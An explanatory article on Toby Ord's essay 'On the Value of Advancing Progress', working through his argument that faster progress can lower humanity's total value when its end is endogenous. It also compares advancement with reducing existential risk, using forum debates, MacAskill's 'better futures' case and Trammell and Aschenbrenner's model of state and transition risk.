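# Toby Ord's "On the Value of Advancing Progress" and the choice between faster progress and lower existential risk

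## Ord's argument: the value of progress depends on how humanity ends

*On the Value of Advancing Progress* is a short essay by the philosopher Toby Ord about how the value of humanity's future would change if all progress arrived a little sooner. The research organisation Forethought published it on 12 July 2024, and it appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, the same month. Ord concludes that advancing progress is good if humanity would end on the same date anyway, and bad if the end would also come sooner. Because people know very little about which of these is true, Ord holds that a standard argument for faster progress is incomplete.

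Ord is a senior researcher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He previously worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to Forethought's profile of him. He founded Giving What We Can, whose members donate to charities they judge highly effective, and wrote *The Precipice* (2020), a book about the dangers to humanity's survival.

The essay bears on two bodies of thought whose proponents do not always engage with each other. One is progress studies, which dates from 2019, when economist Tyler Cowen and entrepreneur Patrick Collison proposed the field in *The Atlantic*. In the passage Cowen reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), they use "progress" to mean the combined economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advancement that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They wanted the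 field to work out how progress happens and help speed it up.

*Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is among the most important moral tasks people face today. Longtermists worry a great deal about existential risk, which Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) defined as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Extinction is the plainest case, but an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would also count. Ord comes from the longtermist side and calls himself an advocate for progress. He accepts the progress movement's central claim, that progress has made people's lives better, and then adds up the consequences over the whole future.

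### A rising curve that stops

Ord begins with a graph of quality of life over time. It has ups and downs but trends upward, because advances in science, technology and values have tended to make lives longer, freer and more prosperous. In a companion chapter, *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord instead plots the value of humanity at each moment. He calls this curve humanity's trajectory, and the area under it is the value of the future.

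Ord considers a temporary burst of faster progress that puts everything permanently a year ahead of where it would have been, including science, technology, the economy, population, culture and moral norms. On the graph, this moves the whole future curve one year to the left, which Ord calls an advancement. He assumes that everything moves ahead together because if only some fields did, the ones left behind might hold them back.

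In the chapter, Ord guesses that advancing progress by a full year might take something like the combined effort of everyone alive working for a year, and he expects that real opportunities would advance it by days. The essay's argument about whether an advancement is good or bad is the same for a day as for a year.

If the curve rises, moving it left makes it higher at almost every date. People in 2100 get the life that people in 2101 would otherwise have had, and so on. This is the standard case for advancing progress. It is better than it may seem, because it rests on life being better at each date than it would have been, not on impatience for good things.

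But the curve ends somewhere, and whether advancing progress changes the date depends on what ends it. Ord calls the end exogenous if its date stays the same when progress advances, and endogenous if the date comes forward along with everything else. His examples of exogenous ends are the sun burning out and natural catastrophes such as an asteroid impact or a supervolcanic eruption. His examples of endogenous ends are a slow accumulation of bureaucracy or decadence, running out of resources prematurely, and catastrophes of humanity's own making, such as nuclear war. The clearest example is a technology that inevitably leads to extinction soon after someone discovers it. If people make every discovery a year earlier, they also make that one a year earlier.

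Ord finds both kinds of end very plausible and allows that the real one may be a mixture. The end also doesn't have to be extinction. It could be a global totalitarian regime that holds quality of life permanently below today's level. In that case, the value of faster progress would depend on whether it brought the regime to power sooner.

### A five-year example

Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of value. If all progress were advanced by one year, the first year would be worth 2.

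| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advancement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| Advancement, exogenous end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| Advancement, endogenous end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

Humanity gives up a year worth 1 whether its end is exogenous or endogenous. It gains an extra year worth 6, a level it would otherwise never have reached, only if the end is exogenous.

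In the bottom row, life is better in each of the first four years than it would have been. These gains add up to 4, which is less than the 5 lost with the fifth year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song.

A steeper curve doesn't make an advancement beneficial when humanity's end is endogenous, and Ord's chapter proves this in a few lines. The proof divides the area under the curve into three pieces. Piece A is the stretch that the advancement skips, worth 1 in the example. Piece B is the rest of the original future, worth 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. Piece C is the short stretch of extra future that humanity would have had if it had not ended when it did, worth 6. Without the advancement, humanity gets A + B. With it, humanity gets B + C if the end is exogenous, and B alone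 if the end is endogenous. With an endogenous end, the advancement therefore always reduces the total by exactly A, whatever the shape of B. If the yearly values were 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the total would still fall by one, from 1,111 to 1,110. Skipping A would be an improvement only if humanity's present value were negative.

Ord says that with an endogenous end the advancement lowers both the total and the average quality of life, but he measures the average from now until the original end date. The missing fifth year therefore counts as zero, and the average drops from 3 to 2.8. If the average covers only the four years that people live through, it rises to 3.5. Someone who cares how good life is for those who live it, but not how long humanity lasts, could therefore welcome the advancement. Ord answers that his argument holds on any view that counts a future with lower total and average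 wellbeing as worse, and that anyone who avoids his conclusion in another way has made the value of progress depend on population ethics, the study of how to compare futures containing different people and different numbers of them. Population ethics is at least as contentious as the causes of extinction, so this objection doesn't restore the simple case for progress.

### How likely an exogenous end has to be

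In the example, the advancement produces a gain of 5 if humanity's end is exogenous, but a loss of only 1 if it is endogenous. Someone who doesn't know which kind of end is coming can weigh the possible gain against the possible loss.

Write *N* for the value of a year now, *F* for the value of a year at the end, and *p* for the chance that the end is exogenous. With probability *p*, humanity swaps a present year for a final one and gains *F* − *N*. With probability 1 − *p*, it loses *N*. The expected change is

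*p* × (*F* − *N*) − (1 − *p*) × *N* = *p* × *F* − *N*,

which is positive whenever *p* is greater than *N* ÷ *F*. The break-even chance is just the present yearly value divided by the final yearly value. If final years are ten times as good as present ones, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough to make advancing progress good in expectation, which is the figure that Ord gives. In the five-year example, where the extra year is worth 6, the break-even chance is one in six.

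Ord calls this a promising way of saving the expected value of progress, but he puts it in a footnote, and it deserves more prominence. Someone who thinks the far future will be a hundred times better than the present needs only a 1% chance of an exogenous end to save that value, and putting the chance below 1% would take a good deal of confidence that humanity will destroy itself.

The formula supports advancing progress less strongly than it seems to, however, because *F* is the value of the final year, which need not be the best one. A civilisation that peaks early and then declines until the sun burns out could have a very low *F*, and if its last years are worse than the present, no probability is high enough. *F* also covers only futures where the end is exogenous, since only those gain the extra year. A civilisation that destroys itself at its height therefore adds nothing to the case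 for advancing progress. How large *F* could be depends partly on ethics. A future spread over many planets might be worth vastly more per year than the present if the number of people counts, but perhaps only several times more if what counts is how well each life goes.

### Why an infinite future hides the problem

Ord thinks economists had not already made this simple argument mainly because their models of progress usually extend forever into the future.

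If the five-year example continued without end, its values would be 1, 2, 3, 4, and so on. Advancing it by a year would give 2, 3, 4, 5, and so on. Every year would be better by one unit, yet the new list would also be the old list without its first entry. When the list is finite, removing the first entry leaves only four values, so filling all five years requires a new one at the end, which raises the question of whether humanity will be around to enjoy it. When the list is infinite, there is always another entry, so the question doesn't arise.

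Ord's later paper on comparing endless streams of value, *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), contains the same shift in reverse. Adding a neutral year worth 0 before the stream 1, 2, 3 and so on delays everything by one period, and gives the same stream as subtracting one unit from every period. Under any rule that ranks a stream as worse when it is lower at every time, the delay is therefore a loss. So with a steadily rising curve and no last year, delay is always bad and advancement is always good, and skipping the year at the start never counts as a loss.

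In the 2024 essay, Ord likens this to a Ponzi scheme. People in each year receive the benefits that would have gone to people a year later, who in turn receive theirs from the year after that. The debt is passed on forever unless there is a last year, when it falls due.

Ord suggests two other reasons for the oversight. Many economic analyses assume pure time preference, meaning that they value a benefit less only because it comes later, so a distant loss counts for almost nothing. And the idea that humanity will not last forever, or that its lifespan might depend on what people do, is surprisingly recent.

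### What the argument leaves standing

Ord writes, "I am not arguing that advancing progress is a bad thing," and he declines to estimate which kind of end is more likely for humanity.

Ord also does not argue for stopping progress. His argument compares progress on its present schedule with the same progress slightly earlier, and stasis is a separate alternative. In the example, a society frozen at the first year's level would need to last fifteen years to produce as much value as the five years of growth. Progress could well be better than stasis even if it eventually kills everyone. If progress is fragile, that is a reason to protect it, but not to speed it up.

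He also sets aside the better-known question of whether reducing existential risk matters more than advancing progress, which he takes up in the companion chapter. People who debate that question treat both as good, whereas this essay is about whether advancing progress is good at all.

Ord insists that the usual evidence can't settle whether advancing progress is worthwhile. Historians have argued in detail that progress has, on average, greatly improved people's lives. Their data show how much life has improved so far, but not whether progress has also brought humanity's end closer. Ord would like economists who write about the value of progress to address the causes of human extinction explicitly, strange as that may seem in an economics paper, and to work out which assumptions would make advancing all progress worthwhile.

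### Differential progress

Another response is to distinguish between kinds of progress and advance some relative to others. Ord calls this "differential progress", and it can change the shape and length of humanity's trajectory as well as its timing.

The idea generalises Bostrom's older proposal of differential technological development, which is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. Bostrom reasoned that banning a technology with large commercial potential would probably fail, but that people might still be able to influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. Vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons, and defences against self-replicating nanomachines should come before the machines. Superintelligence is harder to classify. In 2002 Bostrom put it among the technologies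 worth having early, despite its own dangers, because it could help with many other risks. The EA Forum's *Differential progress* extends the proposal beyond technology, to hastening any progress that lowers risk and delaying any that raises it.

Ord points out that this defence creates a problem for advocates of progress in general. If advancing everything by a year would do harm overall, but advancing some parts of it would do good, then advancing the remaining parts would probably be worse than advancing everything. With made-up numbers, if the total effect is −1 and better morals and institutions contribute +2, everything else must contribute −3, assuming the effects simply add up. The harm might come from technological, economic and scientific progress, since nuclear weapons, climate change and large-scale resource depletion became possible only through it. These kinds of progress are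 also most of what the progress movement wants more of. Ord accepts that the argument may favour boosting moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delaying the technological, economic and scientific kinds.

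## How faster progress compares with lower risk and a better future

Even when advancing progress is good, it may be worth much less than other ways of improving the future. Ord compares it with several of them in his companion chapter by working out how much each would add to the area under humanity's trajectory.

That area is humanity's average value per year multiplied by the number of years humanity lasts. The future could therefore be vastly more valuable than the present century because it contains many more centuries, because those centuries are much better, or both. Ord thinks either factor could be a billion or more. So the size of an action's benefit depends greatly on whether it grows with one factor, both, or neither.

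Adding up value this way requires value to be at least roughly quantitative and separable across time, meaning that each bit of value belongs to a particular time and the total is the sum over all times. Classical utilitarianism fits easily, since the height of the curve is happiness minus suffering at that moment. Views that also value art, knowledge or equality at a given time fit too. But the view that a future is only as good as the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives does not fit, because it makes the value of one happy century depend on how happy all the others are. Ord also leaves out any part of morality that isn't about value, such as unbreakable rules.

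Ord doesn't discount later value. Economists have good reasons to discount future money, because money received sooner can be invested and people who receive it later will probably be richer and need it less. Neither reason applies to value itself. Ord also rejects pure time preference, citing evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when a benefit reaches others, such as future generations. Without discounting, the total value of an endless future could be infinite, so he considers only finite futures and asks what happens as they get longer.

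### Four ways to change the trajectory

Let *v0* be the value of a year now and *vT* the value of a year at the end (*N* and *F* in the break-even calculation above). Let *v̄* be the average value of a year and *T* the number of years humanity has left.

Advancing progress by *d* years is worth about (*vT* − *v0*) × *d* if humanity's end is exogenous, and about −*v0* × *d* if it is endogenous.

Surprisingly, *T* appears in neither formula, even though an advancement lasts as long as humanity survives. Being a year ahead improves each year only by the amount that value would have grown over the next year, and these gains add up to the total rise from *v0* to *vT*. Once value levels off, being a year ahead makes no difference, however long the plateau lasts.

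A speed-up is a lasting increase in the pace of progress. For example, humanity might be one year ahead of schedule after 100 years and ten years ahead after 1,000. Suppose a speed-up cuts the time everything takes by a share *s*. With an exogenous end, humanity gets through its whole original future early and spends the remaining *s* × *T* years at roughly its final level. The speed-up is worth about (*vT* − *v̄*) × *s* × *T*, which is positive only if the final years are better than average. With an endogenous end, humanity passes through all the same levels but spends less time at each, so it loses *v̄* × *s* × *T*.

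A gain adds a fixed amount *b* to every future year, for a total of *b* × *T*. Saving a species or a work of art from destruction might be a gain, if its value is proportional to how long it lasts. An enhancement makes every future year better by the same proportion *k*, for a total of *k* × *v̄* × *T*. Improving the values that guide humanity might be an enhancement.

To include existential risk, Ord supposes that humanity faces all its near-term risk immediately, and that the future is worth roughly nothing if a catastrophe happens. An action that raises the chance of survival by a proportion *r* then raises the expected value of the whole future by the same proportion, a gain of *r* × *v̄* × *T*.

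### A million-year example

Suppose *v0* is 1, *vT* is 10, *v̄* is 9 and *T* is one million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical species. The whole future is then worth 9 million.

| Change | Value | Grows with | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement, exogenous end | (*vT* − *v0*) × *d* | Height of value | One year: +9 |
| Advancement, endogenous end | −*v0* × *d* | Neither | One year: −1 |
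| Speed-up, exogenous end | (*vT* − *v̄*) × *s* × *T* | Both | 1% less time: +10,000 |
| Speed-up, endogenous end | −*v̄* × *s* × *T* | Both, as a loss | 1% less time: −90,000 |
| Gain | *b* × *T* | Duration | 0.01 per year: +10,000 |
| Enhancement | *k* × *v̄* × *T* | Both | 1% better: +90,000 |
| Lower near-term risk | *r* × *v̄* × *T* | Both | 80% to 81% survival: +112,500 |

If progress doesn't affect when humanity ends, advancing all progress by a year is worth 9, or one millionth of the value of the future. Increasing the chance of survival by one millionth of its current level is worth the same. Raising that chance from 80% to 81% is a proportional increase of 1.25%, so it is worth 12,500 times as much as the year of progress.

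These figures leave out the 80% chance of survival, which would multiply every row by 0.8. With it included, the year of progress is worth 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 in expectation and the extra percentage point of survival is worth 0.01 × 9 million = 90,000, so the ratio is still 12,500.

The formulas don't include how hard each change is to achieve, but Ord thinks difficulty also favours reducing risk. A one-in-a-million improvement in survival seems to him much more achievable than advancing all of civilisation by a year. A one-day advancement, which is closer to what he considers realistic, would be only as valuable as an improvement in survival of about one in 365 million.

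The comparison depends heavily on *T*, however. If humanity would last only another thousand years after surviving the near-term risks, with the same levels of value, a year of progress would be worth as much as a one-in-a-thousand rise in the chance of survival. Someone who expects one dangerous century after another, with little chance of getting through them all, should give less weight to the figure of 12,500.

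### When advancing progress could compete

The shape of the curve could also change the ranking. Over a long future, advancing progress beats reducing risk only if the final value is far higher than the average. In a million-year future, a one-year advancement would match a 1% rise in the chance of survival only if the final year were worth about ten thousand times the average year.

If value grew by 1% a year until an end date that progress didn't affect, advancing progress by a year would make every year 1% better, which is as good as a 1% enhancement. But Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for very long, because of physical limits. The value of a civilisation spreading through space might instead grow with the volume it occupies, roughly as the cube of time. Value in the final year would then be four times the yearly average, so advancing progress by a year in a million-year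 future would add about four millionths of the total value.

A tiny chance of very long exponential growth could still dominate the calculation, because the resulting values would be so large. Ord isn't inclined to base his priorities on such remote possibilities, though he admits he has no principled reason for ignoring them.

A high, narrow peak is another exception. If an advancement brought forward the climb to the peak but not the later decline, humanity would spend longer near the peak. This temporary advancement would be worth about *d* times the difference between the peak and the present. It would be worth more than reducing risk only if the peak were extraordinarily high compared with the average.

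Apart from these cases, Ord thinks differential progress is the only way advancing progress could do more long-term good than reducing existential risk. It might lower the risk itself or help make better values permanent. These effects can grow with *T*, so they could easily outweigh the benefit of reaching everything sooner.

### Would it have happened anyway?

The formulas for speed-ups, gains and enhancements assume that the change would never have happened otherwise. Ord thinks this is a serious problem for many proposals. For example, a scientific discovery improves life from then on, but someone else would usually have made it later. In that case, making it earlier has a temporary benefit, or is an advancement if it also brings forward everything that comes after.

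The same goes for some of the largest changes in history. The agricultural revolution seems to have sped up progress, yet farming arose independently in at least five parts of the world. If one group had not invented it, others would have, so the first inventors may have contributed only an advancement. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a speed-up that might never have happened, because people invented it only once.

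Reducing existential risk passes this test much more easily, because nobody can make up for extinction later and existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition. A gain can pass if it saves something irreplaceable. An enhancement is most likely to pass if humanity's values or institutions are about to become permanent, since improving them beforehand could make a difference that later generations wouldn't make themselves.

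### Bostrom's and Christiano's earlier arguments

Nick Bostrom compared speed with safety in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that if civilisation could eventually spread across an enormous number of worlds, even a one-year delay in getting there would waste a huge amount of value. But he concluded that utilitarians should care more about getting there safely than about getting there soon. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for them.

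Ord's formulas show how both claims can be true. The value of advancing progress by a year grows with the height of the curve, which could be immense, but the value of survival also grows with how long humanity lasts. If humanity could last a billion years, and the average value over that time were close to the difference between the final and present values, a 1% proportional rise in the chance of survival would be worth about as much as ten million years of advancement.

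Ord notes that Bostrom was considering a temporary advancement, in which civilisation reaches its full size sooner but the stars still burn out on schedule. Because the end date doesn't move, Bostrom could treat faster progress as good without asking what would end humanity.

In 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress matters little in the very long run because it must eventually stop. He used a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson, which shows that if economic growth continued at 1% of its current rate for 1% of the sun's remaining lifetime, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10¹⁴⁰ times as much as modern society. Value must level off long before then, and faster progress beforehand will not make the people who live after that point any better off. Replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 would make the nineteenth century much better to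 live in, but later events would be the same, only a hundred years earlier.

Ord replied that even with a plateau, an advancement could be worth a great deal in absolute terms, such as an extra year for a civilisation spread over billions of billions of worlds. But with a plateau this benefit doesn't grow with the civilisation's duration, so reducing risk can easily be worth more. Concluding that faster progress might be bad also requires assuming an endogenous end.

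Suppose the value of each year rises from 1 to 10 over two centuries, then stays at 10 until humanity ends at a date that progress doesn't affect. If all progress came a year earlier, the gains during the climb would add up to 9, but no year after it would be better. Nine times the value of a present year is a lot by today's standards, but very little compared with the value of a million years at 10.

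### Preventing extinction or improving what follows

Enhancements and risk reduction have the same mathematical form, so Ord's framework doesn't favour either in principle. The choice depends on whether people can improve the quality of the future by a larger proportion than they can improve the chance of having one, and on whether the improvement would last. Of the changes in his chapter, Ord is most enthusiastic about reducing existential risk, followed by enhancements.

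EA Forum users took up this question during the *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025. They voted on whether "it is better to work on reducing the chance of our extinction" or on "increasing the value of futures where we survive", considering where one more person or grant would do the most good. The organisers' reading list included Ord's classification of trajectory changes.

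"Our" referred to all intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI systems killed everyone but went on to build a civilisation of their own, that could count as survival. Much work on AI safety therefore counted as improving the future, even though its supporters usually think of it as preventing an existential catastrophe. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion during the week, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction in this sense at much less than 1% this century. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and senior research fellow at Forethought, put the chance of passing a point of no return at 1% to 5%. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI, put the chance of extinction at about 90% without one. He expects AI to wipe out all other life and doesn't think the AI would matter morally.

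Philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of improving values and institutions may fade. MacAskill answered that some arrangements could also become permanent this century, for example if a ruler used advanced AI to enforce them. He considered such permanence quite a bit more likely than extinction, while Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

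Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, argued that improving the future could be worth far more than avoiding extinction. He guessed that a surviving civilisation would by default achieve only 0.0001% of the value it could. On that assumption, a 1% chance of making full use of 1% of the universe would be worth a hundred times as much as avoiding extinction. John said his figures weren't well grounded, and in practice he puts more resources into reducing extinction risk, partly because he doesn't want to die in his thirties.

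Independent researcher Michael St Jules favoured improving the future for a different reason. He doesn't think bringing happy people into existence makes things better, so in his view preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die. If humanity survives, improving the future could benefit far more beings. Mogensen replied that the arguments against St Jules's premise are extremely strong. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), where users explained their votes, a few said they expected the future to be bad overall. In that case, *v̄* in Ord's formula would be negative and raising the chance of survival would do harm.

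Voters who chose reducing extinction risk most often cited tractability. Several in the thread thought improving the future might well matter more but doubted that anyone knew how to do it. Tremlett, who ran the event, was also wary of shaping the future according to today's values, since ideals that looked unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now.

### MacAskill's case for better futures

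MacAskill made a fuller case in August 2025, in Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures*. He multiplies the chance of avoiding a nearly worthless future, which he calls Surviving, by the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid one, which he calls Flourishing. Suppose Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10% of the value of the best feasible future. Eliminating the remaining risk would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best feasible value. Raising Flourishing to 100% would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much.

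The factor of 36 measures how much room there is for improvement, not how much good a given effort would do. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be as good as eliminating the risk, because both are proportional increases of 25%. Ord's formulas give the same result. But Surviving can rise by at most 25%, whereas Flourishing could rise tenfold.

Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) adds that worlds at higher risk of catastrophe may also have worse futures if they survive. Suppose a well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value, while a badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. If both are equally likely, the average future is worth 10%. But someone who has just prevented a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, and should expect a future worth only 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then about a fifth as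 valuable as it would be if the future were worth the 10% average. Ord's simple model leaves this out because it assumes that the size of the risk is unrelated to the quality of the future afterwards.

Forethought also expects improving the future to remain much more neglected, because most people already want to avoid dying and have no comparable desire to see distant galaxies put to good use. Using the US government's figure of about $10 million for a statistical life, MacAskill estimated in the symposium that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of everyone in the country dying. Other participants objected that officials use this figure to choose between small safety measures, and that it may be a poor guide to what people would pay to prevent extinction.

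MacAskill concedes that tractability is the weakest part of his case. A single organisation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but giving AI systems rights or deciding who owns other solar systems would require laws and perhaps treaties. But he points out that work on AI takeover also looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical once people had spent years on it.

The supplement roughly estimates that the problem of poor futures is about 100 times larger than the problem of not surviving and 10 to 100 times more neglected, but 10 to 100 times less tractable. Since the last two roughly cancel out, improving the future should be about 100 times higher priority. Yet Forethought concludes only that the two are at least comparable, so the authors don't seem to put much weight on their own numbers.

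The two goals can also conflict. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a hypothetical world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would make the future permanently 5% less valuable. If the future is worth 100, the world government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95. Someone who aimed only to minimise existential risk would still choose it.

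A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post making the same case, objected that most permanent changes of this sort would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes. Ord draws the line in about the same place. On that definition, preventing a regime that would destroy 95% of the future's value counts as reducing existential risk, but preventing one that would destroy 5% does not. A focus on existential risk therefore leaves out more if more of the possible permanent changes are closer to the 5% kind.

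## Whether faster progress raises or lowers existential risk

Ord's two cases assume that humanity ends on a definite date, which advancing progress changes in one case but not the other. A more realistic description of the danger uses a hazard rate, the chance of existential catastrophe per year given that humanity has survived until then. A hazard curve shows this rate over time. A survival curve shows the chance that humanity still exists at each date, starting at 100% and falling faster when the hazard rate is higher.

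Hazard rates allow a third possibility, that advancing progress makes humanity safer. Ord's essay mentions this only in a footnote, but most of the economic case for faster progress as a way to reduce risk depends on it.

### Skipping a year with or without its danger

Suppose the coming year carries a 0.1% risk of extinction, and all progress jumps ahead by a year.

If the survival curve doesn't shift, humanity is as likely as before to reach any given date. This is equivalent to an exogenous end.

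If the survival curve moves a year earlier, humanity still faces the 0.1% risk from the skipped year. The chance of surviving to 2100 becomes what the chance of surviving to 2101 would have been. This is equivalent to an endogenous end, and it happens when the danger comes from developing new technology, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) calls transition risk. For example, an experiment that might release a deadly virus is about as dangerous this year as next year.

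If the hazard curve moves a year earlier, humanity never faces the skipped year's risk. This happens when the danger comes from spending time at a given level of technology, which Bostrom calls state risk. For example, each year that hostile powers point nuclear weapons at each other carries some chance of war, so leaving that stage a year sooner means one less year in which a war could start.

In the million-year example, where the present year is worth 1 and the whole future about 9 million, the three cases come out very differently:

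| Effect of advancing progress by a year | The skipped year's 0.1% risk | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Survival curve stays put | Humanity still faces it | About +9 |
| Survival curve moves a year earlier | Humanity still faces it | −1 |
| Hazard curve moves a year earlier | Humanity avoids it | About +9,000 |

The gain of 9,000 is 0.1% of 9 million, and the lost year barely reduces it. Under pure state risk, advancing progress is worthwhile if the skipped year carries a risk of at least about one in nine million. Under pure transition risk, skipping the year avoids no risk, so only the loss of one year remains.

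### A version with no fixed end date

A commenter on Ord's essay tried to show that his argument works without a definite end date for humanity. Suppose progress rises and falls unpredictably, and the risk of extinction at any moment depends only on the current level of progress. Now suppose an intervention raises progress straight to a higher level. Humanity would probably have reached that level anyway, and its prospects from there would have been the same. So the jump seems to lose the value of the time in between and gain nothing.

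The commenter then noticed a missing term, because humanity might die out on the way. Let *B* be the expected value of the time before humanity reaches the higher level, *P* the chance of reaching it alive, and *V* the expected value of the future from there. Without the jump, the future is worth *B* + *P* × *V*. With the jump, it is worth *V*. The jump is therefore an improvement if

(1 − *P*) × *V* > *B*.

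The commenter thought the original conclusion would still hold if *P* was close to 1, but when the future is valuable, *P* has to be very close to 1. In the million-year example *P* is 99.9%, and the jump still gains 9,000 and loses 1. A risk that depends only on the level of progress is state risk, so this attempt to generalise Ord's argument leads to the case where the argument is most likely to fail.

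### Adding up risk by technology level

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, covers the question in the most detail. Trammell is an economist, and Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI employee who wrote the first version alone in 2020.

Their simplest model has one variable, the level of technology *A*, which rises without limit. The hazard rate *δ* depends only on *A*. Cumulative risk, *X*, is the area under the hazard curve, and the chance of long-term survival is e^(−*X*). A cumulative risk of 0.1 means a 90% chance of survival, and a risk of 1 means 37%. If cumulative risk is infinite, eventual catastrophe is certain.

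The key step is to add up risk by technology level instead of by year. Each level contributes its hazard rate multiplied by the time humanity spends there, which is one divided by the pace of progress:

*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) ÷ (d*A*/d*t*) d*A*.

For example, if humanity spends 50 years at a stage with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year, this adds 0.1 to cumulative risk. Getting through the same stage in 25 years adds only 0.05.

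Cumulative risk is finite only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough as technology improves. In that case, both an advancement and a speed-up reduce it. If cumulative risk is infinite, the chance of long-term survival is already zero, so an advancement can't lower it, and a speed-up might make survival possible. Faster progress may bring a dangerous period sooner and so look reckless to the people living through it, but in this model it never reduces the chance of long-term survival. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) point out that concern for the short term could therefore justify slowing technology, which is the opposite of how people usually see the debate.

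In this model, stopping progress eventually leads to catastrophe, because the hazard rate stays above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might well be lower than it is now, but humanity would have to go through the nuclear standoffs and the rest of the century's dangers again. If this happened often enough, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

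Ord's question still matters if cumulative risk is infinite. Even if catastrophe is certain, a civilisation can last a long or a short time, and faster progress could shorten its life by moving it sooner from a safe stage to a dangerous one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can reduce life expectancy this way. Their result is about the chance that humanity escapes catastrophe altogether, so it can't show that faster progress is harmless when that chance is zero.

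### Why richer societies might choose safety

Nothing in the model so far gives reason to expect technology to become safer. If technology has made the world more dangerous up to now, the case for speeding it up relies on what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

They therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption to give up for safety. The economy could provide consumption of *A*, but the planner allows only a share *x* of it. The hazard rate is

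*δ* = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β.

They assume that α is positive, so better technology always increases the hazard rate if *x* stays the same. They also assume that β is greater than α, so society could always reduce the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and spending all further growth on safety. Finally, they assume that β is greater than 1, so each further sacrifice of consumption reduces the hazard rate by less than the one before.

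While people are poor, extra consumption is very valuable to them and they have less to lose, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rate rises. Once they are rich, extra consumption matters less and their future is worth more, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety and the hazard rate falls. The authors call this upside-down U an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar rise and fall of pollution as countries get richer. The risk can rise and then fall this way even if the planner doesn't care much about distant generations.

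Faster growth now helps because it shortens the time spent at each level, and because the prospect of a richer future makes it worth spending more on safety today.

Whether the hazard rate falls fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Even with the planner's best policy, humanity has a chance of long-term survival only if γ is greater than 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they consider a central estimate from macroeconomics.

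Their simulation starts in 1949, roughly when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. Technology grows by 2% a year. The hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks about 25 years from now. From today onwards, humanity has about a 65% chance of survival. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, humanity would skip ten years of risk, cumulative risk would fall by about 0.011, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

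The improvement is small because most of the danger comes later. With the simulation's numbers, the authors' formula implies that the hazard rate eventually falls by only about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, and skipping ten years still leaves centuries of risk.

Still, 0.7 percentage points is a proportional increase of about 1.1%. In the million-year example, that increase is worth about 100,000, while skipping ten present years loses about 10. State risk could therefore turn faster progress from a minor benefit into a large one, though faster progress might not be the most efficient way to reduce risk. At a hazard rate of 0.1%, a more realistic advancement of one day would raise the chance of survival by only about one part in 365,000.

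The simulation is an illustration, not a forecast. The authors took the present hazard rate from a much-cited 2007 figure and chose some other numbers partly to make the curve easy to see. In the simulation, the best policy is to spend nothing on safety until the hazard rate peaks. The authors call this result potentially unappealing and show that a small change to the hazard formula would avoid it.

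### When development itself is dangerous

Under transition risk, getting through each level quickly may not help, because the danger comes from the new technologies themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner represent this by making the hazard rate proportional to the pace of development raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the pace halves the time spent at each level, so the result depends on how much the hazard rate rises:

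| ζ | Hazard rate at double the pace | Total risk at each level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure state risk) | Unchanged | Halved |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as high | 0.7 times as high |
| 1 | Doubled | Unchanged |
| 2 | Four times as high | Doubled |

Without a policy response, faster development therefore lowers cumulative risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ is 1, and raises it if ζ is above 1. Ord calls this a promising way to move between state and transition risk.

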